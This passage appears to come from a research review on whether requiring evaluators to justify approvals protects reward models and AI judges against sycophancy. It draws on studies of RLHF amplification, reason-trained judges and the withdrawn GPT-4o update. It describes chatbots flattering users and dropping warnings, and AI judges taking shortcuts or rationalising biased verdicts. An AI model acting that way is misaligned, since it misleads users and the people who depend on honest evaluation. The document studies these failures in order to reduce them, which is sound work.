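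An organisation could measure g by showing evaluators a reply either with or without an added compliment. Assuming the compliment doesn't make the reply any better, g is the amount by which it raises the log-odds of approval. For example, if the approval rate rises from 73% to 82%, g is 0.5.

In a comparison, the evaluator in effect weighs one reply's quality minus threshold against the other's:

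P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((r(A) − b(A)) − (r(B) − b(B))))

If both replies face the same threshold, b cancels out and leaves the Bradley-Terry formula. Comparisons therefore protect the reward model from a uniform shift in the threshold, but not from leniency towards flattery. In the example, that leniency would lead evaluators to choose the flattering reply over the honest one 55% of the time instead of 43%.

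### Training a model to write the annotators' reasons

A developer could try to teach a reward model more by training it on the justifications as well as the verdicts. The NVIDIA researchers tested this in 2024. Annotators had written justifications, averaging about 100 words, for every preference. The researchers trained one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to read a prompt and two replies, write a justification and then name the better reply. They trained another version on the same comparisons to name the better reply without writing a justification.

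They tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, each with a known better reply. In the "hard chat" tasks, the model must tell a great reply from a good one.

| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

Learning to write the reasons made the model worse overall, mainly in maths and code. It did slightly better on hard chat, which the researchers consider closest to what their annotators had judged. The model may therefore have learned something from the justifications that helped it judge ordinary replies but not technical ones.

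The researchers suggest that a model can work out for itself why one reply is better, and that it does this more effectively than when it relies on people's explanations. They caution that their dataset had only about 6,600 tasks and that annotators received little guidance on how to write their reasons.

The position of the verdict in the justifications may also have caused problems. In 57.6% of them, the verdict appeared only in the first sentence, and in another 27.5% it appeared in both the first and the last. The researchers moved the verdict to the end, so the model learned to give reasons before a verdict from text that people had mostly written to explain a verdict they had already stated. The annotators may still have thought of their reasons before deciding, since people often write the conclusion first. But a defence of a verdict may leave out the comparisons that someone would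 need to reach it.

The training method may also be a cause, since it rewarded the model for predicting each word of the justification. Because only a few of those words stated the verdict, much of the training went into imitating how annotators wrote.

Neither version matched NVIDIA's best standard reward model, which scored 94.1. That model also needed much less compute to run, because it didn't have to write hundreds of words for each comparison. The researchers thought models that write reasons would be most useful for helping people make a final decision.

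### Reasons written by a model that already knew the verdict

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had more success with reasons written by a language model. They took two existing preference datasets, told a small language model which reply had won each comparison and asked it to explain why. They then trained a chatbot directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, and also trained it to write the explanations.

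On one dataset, a chatbot trained on 9,000 comparisons without explanations won about 60% of its contests against a version that had received no preference training. When the comparisons included explanations, the chatbot reached the same rate after 3,000 comparisons and eventually passed 66%. GPT-4o judged these contests.

By design, the model received the verdict before writing the explanations, so they were after-the-fact defences. A reason can therefore be useful for training even if it played no part in the original choice, but it has to fit the comparison. When Just and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that they described the wrong replies, a chatbot trained on them won fewer than 1% of its contests against the one trained on the original explanations. A chatbot trained on explanations with their meaning reversed won 10%.

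Chatbots learned faster from general explanations than from detailed ones. The researchers suggest this is because qualities such as clarity and conciseness come up in many examples, so a chatbot can apply them widely. On one dataset, the chatbot trained with explanations wrote replies less than a fifth as long as those of the chatbot trained without them. General explanations may teach a chatbot style efficiently, but a reward model that has to find a false claim or a broken line of code needs to learn more than a preference for concise replies.

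### Rewarding a judge for finding the same faults

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a way to use human reasons without making a model imitate their wording. The team, from Alibaba and Fudan University, used NVIDIA's newer HelpSteer3 data. Its first author is not the Wang who led the NVIDIA work.

The team was concerned that a judge can choose the right reply for bad reasons. In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Reply A exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. People preferred reply B, which met the limit and included the name. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because B stated that its advertisements were under 100 characters and used emojis. o3-mini hadn't checked the length. The larger o3 model did check, and found three of the four points that people had made.

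Wang and colleagues trained their judges as follows:

1. A language model splits the annotators' justifications into separate, specific points. It merges duplicates and drops vague remarks such as "the response is perfectly helpful".
2. The judge reads the prompt and both replies, lists its own reasons in order of importance, and then gives a verdict.
3. Another model matches the judge's reasons with the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so the judge can't get credit for several points with one broad statement.
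4. The judge receives a score for its reasons, which is higher if it finds more of the human points and lists them near the top.
5. Training multiplies this score by 1 if the verdict agrees with the human one and by 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose annotators made four points and the judge lists five reasons, of which the first, second and fourth match. At each match, the score takes the share of reasons so far that have matched, which gives 1, 1 and 3/4. It adds these up and divides by the number of human points:

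(1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69

If the same three matches had come third, fourth and fifth, the score would have been 0.36. The reward is zero in either order if the verdict is wrong, and it is also zero if the verdict is correct but its reasons match none of the human points.

The researchers trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model this way and compared them with versions rewarded only for correct verdicts. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences without being misled by style, and JudgeBench has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

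| Model | What training rewarded | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

During training, both kinds of judge agreed with the human verdicts about equally often. On new tests, the judges rewarded only for verdicts did worse, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts that worked mainly on familiar examples.

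The team then used the two larger judges to train chatbots. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test scored by an AI judge, the chatbot trained with the reasons-based judge scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the other. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

### One-sided praise

Wang and colleagues found that rewarding only verdicts made the judges' reasons worse. They counted how often the reasons had particular flaws before training and after each kind of training.

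| Flaw | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises one reply without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Concerns only style | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Can't be checked against the replies | 2.3% | 21.2% | About 0.2% or less |

A judge model rewarded only for its verdict gets no extra reward for writing good reasons. Checking a reply takes more work than praising it, and if both lead to the right verdict about equally often, the reward doesn't favour checking. Human annotators who are paid for labels and get no feedback on their reasons are in a similar position.

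The instructions for splitting human justifications said to keep only points about problems or errors. In one example about a television series, an annotator had written that a reply "correctly identifies the episode", and the model discarded this for lack of detail. A merit could be kept if it was contrasted with a fault, as when reply A left out a product's name and reply B included it. But praise on its own could rarely match a human point, which gave judges a strong incentive to stop writing it, so the fall to 0.05% doesn't mean that they learned to praise replies more carefully.

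The best result for training on human reasons comes mainly from reasons against replies. The annotators had to justify every choice, but a rule requiring them to list only the faults in each reply might have produced nearly the same training data. Listing faults is enough to choose between two replies, but it works less well when an evaluator judges a single reply, because approving a reply with no faults would give this method no human reasons to match.

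### Good reasons with the wrong verdict

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The judges then gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasons in 7.8% of cases, because nothing in the training connected the two. The rate was 0.9% when the reward multiplied the scores for reasons and verdict.

Adding the two scores led to even more contradictions. In one version, the reasons counted for 80% of the reward and the verdict for 20%. A judge whose reasons scored 0.5 would get 0.6 with the right verdict and 0.4 with the wrong one. If the scores were multiplied, it would get 0.5 with the right verdict and 0 with the wrong one. Judges trained on the sum contradicted themselves 16.5% of the time.

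They were nevertheless slightly more accurate, averaging 85.5% on the two benchmarks, compared with 84.6% for the judges trained with the multiplied reward. The gap is small, but it shows that a judge can give accurate verdicts that don't follow from its stated reasons. A developer who needs only the verdicts might accept that mismatch, but the multiplied reward is better for anyone who reads the reasons to decide whether to trust a verdict.

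### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

Training on human reasons lowered accuracy in NVIDIA's experiment and raised it in Alibaba's. But NVIDIA compared a model that wrote reasons with one that didn't, while Alibaba compared two judges that both wrote reasons, only one of which was rewarded for the content of its reasons. Alibaba's results therefore don't show that a judge that writes reasons beats one that gives only a verdict.

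The models also learned in different ways. NVIDIA's model had to predict the annotators' words, including vague remarks and turns of phrase. Alibaba's judges were rewarded for raising the same specific points as the annotators, in any wording. They also wrote their reasons before giving a verdict, whereas NVIDIA had to rearrange text that mostly began with the verdict.

The data had improved too. HelpSteer3 is several times larger than its predecessor and includes code, science and other languages. NVIDIA's 2024 model had fallen furthest behind in maths and code. The newer base models may also have been better at using reasons. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Applying Alibaba's method to the 2024 data would show whether the old justifications were poor or the training used them badly.

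*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers some evidence on the comparison that Alibaba didn't make. Chatbots trained with ordinary AI judges received rising scores from those judges but falling scores from a stronger reference judge. Chatbots trained with judges that reasoned before scoring received very high scores from both those judges and the reference judge. But the reference judge was also a language model, so the chatbots may have learned to produce answers that AI judges in general score highly. The judges' reasoning also wasn't trained to match human justifications.

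### Does the judge learn to rationalise too?

Annotators sometimes invent their reasons after reaching a verdict, and a judge rewarded for matching those reasons might learn to do the same. The harm depends on whether the reasons are true and what they leave out.

Suppose an annotator rejects an advertisement because they dislike its tone, and only then notices that it is too long. If they give the reason as "it exceeds 100 characters", they are rationalising, but a judge that learns from this reason to count characters has learned a useful check. Results from Just and colleagues also suggest that reasons found after the verdict can help.

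An invented fault is worse because the judge could be rewarded for repeating it. Wang and colleagues used a model to split the justifications and told it not to evaluate the replies itself. That model would therefore remove "poorly written" for being vague, but it could keep a false claim that a date was wrong unless another annotator contradicted it.

The most serious problem arises when annotators leave out what influenced them. Suppose they prefer a reply because it flatters them, but their justification cites a small formatting fault in the honest reply. Training then rewards the judge for choosing the flattering reply and citing the formatting, so it learns the annotators' bias along with a respectable explanation for it. A judge trained only on verdicts would also learn the bias, but training wouldn't reward it for giving that explanation.

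Written reasons may not reveal a bias towards flattery. NVIDIA researchers used a language model to classify the justifications in their 2024 dataset. It classified 5.9% as mentioning qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% as mentioning whether a reply agreed with the user or matched the user's style. The researchers attribute these low rates to their instructions, which told annotators to focus on substance. They may be right, but annotators influenced by flattery without realising it would have written the same things.

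A developer could test this by adding compliments to randomly chosen replies before annotators compare them. They would train one judge on the verdicts alone and another on the verdicts and reasons, then add compliments to new replies. If the second judge's verdicts shifted as much as the first's but its reasons never mentioned the compliments, it would have learned to rationalise. Wang and colleagues didn't run such a test, and their measure couldn't have detected the problem because it treats the annotators' reasons as correct.

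*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a related test in which AI judges compared two summaries of a document, one from a language model and the other from an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers kept the summaries the same but changed their labels. Some judges saw no labels, while others saw the true sources, the sources swapped, or an impressive badge that meant nothing. The judges' verdicts and explanations both shifted towards what the labels suggested.

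A stricter procedure made the judges' verdicts considerably more stable, though a stable verdict can still be wrong. The judges first had to write notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations from the document. They couldn't change these notes afterwards and had to base their scores and final ranking on them alone. This makes it harder for a judge to find new reasons for a verdict it has already reached, although it might still choose quotations to support a summary it already prefers.

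### Checking reasons without human ones

An AI judge's reasons can agree with its verdict even when both are wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, used a program to infer a verdict from each judge's written reasons. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human one, its reasons still supported its own verdict 65.8% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the program recovered people's verdicts from their own reasons only 81% to 88% of the time in six languages. Training a judge not to contradict itself therefore makes its reasons easier to follow, but gives little assurance that they are right.

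Agreement with human reasons is an imperfect standard too. The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested matched only about 40% of the human points. Some of the models' other reasons may have been wrong, but others may have been valid points that annotators missed or couldn't fit within HelpSteer3's 50-word limit.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, proposed a way to score a judge's reasons without human ones. Their system checks whether:

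- the evidence for each claim is real and the conclusions follow from it
- the reasons cover the important differences between the replies, which a separate model has listed without seeing the judge's answer
- the claims that pass these checks are enough to support the verdict.

The system multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so that a high score on one check can't make up for a very low score on another. If a judge's reasons are sound and support the verdict (0.9 on both) but miss almost everything important (0.1), the combined score is 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.63.

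The researchers collected eight judgements of each comparison from existing models. When all eight verdicts were correct, the researchers trained the judge to prefer the best-justified judgement to the worst. A small Qwen3 model trained this way was 76.2% accurate on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% when trained on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, a judge had to pick the right reply in both orders to be marked correct, so these figures aren't comparable with Alibaba's.

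This approach could suit approvals better, because it doesn't require every reason to be a fault. An evaluator who approves a reply could list the claims they checked, and a model could look for anything important missing from the list. However, Sun and colleagues tested only comparisons and used AI models to do the checking, so a fault that those models overlook would not be penalized. Their method also relies on human labels to decide which verdict is correct. If annotators prefer flattering replies, the judge learns to prefer them too, and to support that preference with better evidence.

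## Whether justifying approvals protects against sycophantic outputs

No published experiment appears to have tested whether evaluators approve fewer sycophantic outputs when they have to justify their approvals. Any conclusion about the requirement is therefore an inference from studies of how much evaluators favour agreement, how training magnifies that preference and how written arguments change people's minds.

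### How strongly people favour agreement

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the reply was. Later results are more mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 42,000 examples from three sets of human preferences. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

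| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often largest when the user was right. The datasets differed sharply when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and by 3 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

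Community Alignment is also the only one of the three whose annotators explained many of their choices in writing. We would expect its gap to be narrower if giving reasons protected people against flattery, but the dataset differs in other ways, any of which could have narrowed the gap. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, its annotators went through a training phase and attention tests, and they chose among four replies, most of which a model had written to represent diverse values.

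People also tend to like sycophantic chatbots in direct conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. But people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

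*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that sycophantic versions of a response didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary version, and that ratings fell once validation became excessive. Evaluators already seem to dislike crude flattery, so requiring them to justify approvals would have to help them with milder flattery to add protection.

### How training magnifies a small preference

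A slight preference among evaluators can produce a very sycophantic chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how. Suppose a chatbot gives reply y with probability π(y) before reinforcement learning. With idealised training, its new probability of giving that reply is proportional to

π(y) × e^(β × r(y))

Here r(y) is the reward and β is how strongly training pushes the chatbot towards high rewards. Suppose the chatbot initially agrees 20% of the time with a user who says Einstein failed maths, and corrects the user the other 80%. Agreeing gets a reward of 1.2 and correcting gets 1.0, as in the earlier example where evaluators chose the flattering reply 55% of the time.

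| Strength of training (β) | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |

The paper's central condition is that, with light training, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward r than correcting ones. With stronger training, the comparison is between the averages of e^(β × r), which give more weight to the replies with the highest rewards.

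Correction can have a higher average reward than agreement even when evaluators prefer most agreeing replies to it. Suppose there are ten equally likely agreeing replies and one correction. Evaluators choose each of nine agreeing replies over the correction 55% of the time, but choose the tenth only 5% of the time because it is so fawning. In log-odds, the nine mild preferences are 0.2 each and the strong dislike is −2.94, so the agreeing replies average −0.11 relative to the correction. Very gentle training would therefore reduce agreement, but stronger training would mostly drop the fawning reply and make the other nine more common. Requiring evaluators to give reasons would offer little protection if it helped them reject only the most blatant flattery.

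Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. The formula assumes unlimited data and perfect training, but it correctly predicted the direction of the change.

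The researchers suggest that evaluators may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Requiring a reason is less likely to help when evaluators share the mistake, because they can sincerely write "accurate" and approve.

### People and AI judges on the same replies

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how much people and AI models prefer agreement. They generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For each question, a language model wrote two replies that differed mainly in how much they validated the user.

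People preferred the more agreeable version about 50% of the time, while three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75–85% of the time. Four reward models chose it about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs. A reward model can therefore match people's overall rate without having learned when people find agreement appropriate.

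Evaluators in this study had to justify every choice, and the researchers warned that they would not accept submissions without enough detail. Under this requirement, evaluators showed no overall preference for agreeable replies. However, the study had no comparison group that gave only verdicts, so evaluators might have made the same choices without writing anything. The opinions also weren't the evaluators' own, so agreeable replies didn't flatter them personally.

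The AI judges had to write justifications too, but only after stating their verdicts, so the reasons could not change the verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the judges would have chosen if they had reasoned first.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

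OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

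Thumbs-up ratings showed OpenAI that people liked a reply but not why. Requiring reasons might have revealed that some users approved of replies because they felt validated, with comments such as "it finally took my side". But the users were judging conversations in which the chatbot was flattering them, and many might have written "helpful" and meant it. Many others would probably have stopped clicking thumbs up if they had to write something, which would have changed the balance of the ratings even if nobody had reconsidered a reply.

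OpenAI's decision to release the update also shows the risk of requiring better support for objections than for approvals. Some expert testers had correctly said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the fault. OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of impressions like the testers', even when user tests look good.

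### The argument that reasons protect evaluators

Someone who expects a two-sided requirement to reduce sycophancy could argue as follows:

1. Flattering outputs often win approval because evaluators take a quick liking to them.
2. An evaluator who has to give reasons related to the task must go back to the content.
3. If an output flatters the user instead of helping, a second look shows that its content is weak.
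4. An evaluator who notices the weakness will reject the output.
5. Honest outputs survive a second look, so the requirement reduces approval of flattery more than approval of honesty.

The user studies support the first step, at least for people judging their own conversations. The second step depends on what counts as a reason. A loose rule would let evaluators justify an approval with "friendly and encouraging" without looking at the output again, and some instructions even make agreement a legitimate reason for approval.

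Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such instructions when they asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". An evaluator could justify approving flattery by citing these criteria. The researchers then trained a small model using criteria for 20 values they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value.

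The third step works when a reply states a checkable falsehood, but less well when the fault is an omission, because everything in the reply may be true. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The reply mentions "various theories" and calls the science complex, but omits that the evidence strongly contradicts the claim. An evaluator who already knows this will see the problem, but one who doesn't might reread the reply and find it balanced.

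Flattery may still influence evaluators who notice it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The participants were discussing conflicts in their own lives, so evaluators reading other people's conversations may find it easier to act on what they notice.

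### The argument that flattery supplies its own reasons

A critic could reply that the requirement would do little or even make matters worse:

1. A persuasive output contains reasons for approving it.
2. An evaluator who needs a reason can copy one of these without checking it.
3. Reading arguments for a claim makes the claim seem more plausible, even if it is false.
4. Writing the arguments down makes the evaluator more confident in the approval.
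5. The requirement therefore leaves the wrong approval in place and makes the evaluator less willing to change it.

An evaluator can easily copy a justification from a reply that says something like "your plan is sound because you have tested it on past data". The evaluator can write "the user's plan is well tested", which looks like a reason based on the content.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* tested the third step. The researchers took 100 common-sense questions from two collections, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and chose a correct and a wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ones from people who had seen no arguments.

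| What people read | Correct, social | Wrong, social | Correct, general | Wrong, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and lowered the ratings of correct ones, perhaps because an argument for something obvious made people doubt that it was obvious. The gap between the two ratings shrank by a quarter to a half in every condition, so the arguments seem to have made people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But these people only read arguments. Someone who has to write a reason might examine the answer more critically, or become more attached to the argument they borrow.

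There is little evidence for the fourth step. In the experiments on choice blindness, explaining a choice made people like it slightly more for a few minutes. Koriat and colleagues found that writing a supporting reason didn't reduce people's overconfidence, but they didn't show that it increased it. Greater confidence would matter mainly if evaluators also rated how strong their preference was or could change their verdict after hearing an objection.

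The critic's conclusion is therefore too strong, but the first three steps of the argument make it plausible that an open-ended request for reasons would often fail to stop mild, well-argued flattery.

### AI judges that reasoned first and still approved

AI judges may be even easier to persuade than people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* also tested 17 language models, and arguments supporting wrong answers raised the models' ratings of those answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. OpenAI's models may have favored arguments written by GPT-4o, but ratings by other developers' models rose nearly as much.

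*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges approve too readily even when the output isn't flattering anyone. In the study, 14 models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by students. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge could approve nearly everything and still have high overall accuracy.

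These judges had to justify approvals as well as rejections. The prompt required them to find the student's mistakes, compare the code with a corrected version and write a short analysis of each piece of feedback. The required format put this analysis before the verdict. Requiring reasons first wasn't enough to prevent the over-approval. The experiment didn't include a group of judges that gave no reasons, so it can't show whether the analysis helped.

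The sample approval in the prompt may have set a poor example. Its analysis, that the teaching assistant "has correctly identified the mistake" and its fix, restates the verdict without describing any check. A judge that copied this style could have approved almost any feedback.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Under the two overlapping distributions described earlier, these rates put the averages about 1.1 standard deviations apart. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback would have the same gap. Gemini's better record on invalid feedback therefore looks like the result of a higher approval threshold rather than a better ability to tell valid feedback from invalid.

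Adding more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues rejected any feedback that at least four judges had called invalid, they caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. In more than a quarter of the invalid cases, every judge missed the same faults, so no voting rule could have caught them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that errors within other AI panels were so strongly correlated that extra votes added little.

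Newer judges are probably better, but the problem hasn't disappeared. The 2026 test of judges of computer-using agents, described earlier, found a similar lean towards approval. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, including sycophancy, and reports that strong judges were still highly susceptible to several of them.

### Four demands on one flattering reply

The forms of justification described earlier differ in how much they might protect against flattery. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency, and the chatbot raises concerns. The user answers that they have tested their strategy on past data, have an exit plan and only want help finding a good interest rate. The chatbot then drops its concerns, tells the user they have clearly thought it through, and suggests comparing credit unions, online lenders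 and their bank.

The researchers class this as clearly sycophantic because the chatbot dropped its warning as soon as the user objected. A better reply would respect the user's right to decide but say that the interest rate matters less than the risk of investing borrowed money. The table illustrates what someone inclined to approve the sycophantic reply might write, and does not report experimental results.

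| What the form demands | What the evaluator might write | What happens to the missing warning |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is good | "It respects the user's choice and gives practical advice" | The evaluator has no reason to think of it |
| Quote evidence | "Credit unions often have the best rates if you're a member" | No quotation can show it, because it isn't there |
| List the checks made | "I checked that these lenders offer personal loans" | A reader can see that the evaluator didn't check for it |
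| State the best case for rejection | "It dropped a sensible warning because the user objected" | The evaluator has to consider it before approving |

Asking evaluators what is good about a reply probably offers the least protection against sycophancy, since a flattering reply is designed to have pleasant qualities. If evaluators must quote the reply, they at least have to open it, but they can choose its soundest sentence. Requiring a quotation would work better against a reply that contains a false claim, provided evaluators have to quote the most important claim and check it.

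A list of checks is more useful if the organisation specifies some of them. It could ask evaluators whether the user's main claim is true, and whether the chatbot abandoned an earlier warning without a good reason. An evaluator would then have to look at the previous message or lie about it. Specified checks protect only against the kinds of sycophancy the organisation has anticipated, but a vague instruction to "check the reply" would leave the evaluator to decide what matters.

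Asking for the best case for rejection seems the most promising of the four, because the evaluator has to search for a fault that nobody has named in advance. It also resembles the instruction that made people more realistic in Koriat and colleagues' experiment. An evaluator who wants to approve could still choose a weak objection, such as "it names only two online lenders".

The same demand could make evaluators less likely to approve honest replies. The best case against a reply that repeats the warning might be "it lectures someone who asked only about interest rates", and an evaluator who has just written that may reject the reply. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, opposing arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers by more than a point but those of wrong answers by only about half a point. Wrong answers had less room to fall, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an organisation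 that uses this demand should apply it to every reply, and should let evaluators answer the objection as well as state it.

An experiment could compare the four demands with a group that gives no reasons. Evaluators would judge matched honest and sycophantic replies, along with some conversations where the user is right and agreement is appropriate. A demand would protect against sycophancy only if it reduced approval of sycophantic replies more than approval of honest ones, because raising the threshold for approval equally for both would leave the reward model's ranking unchanged.
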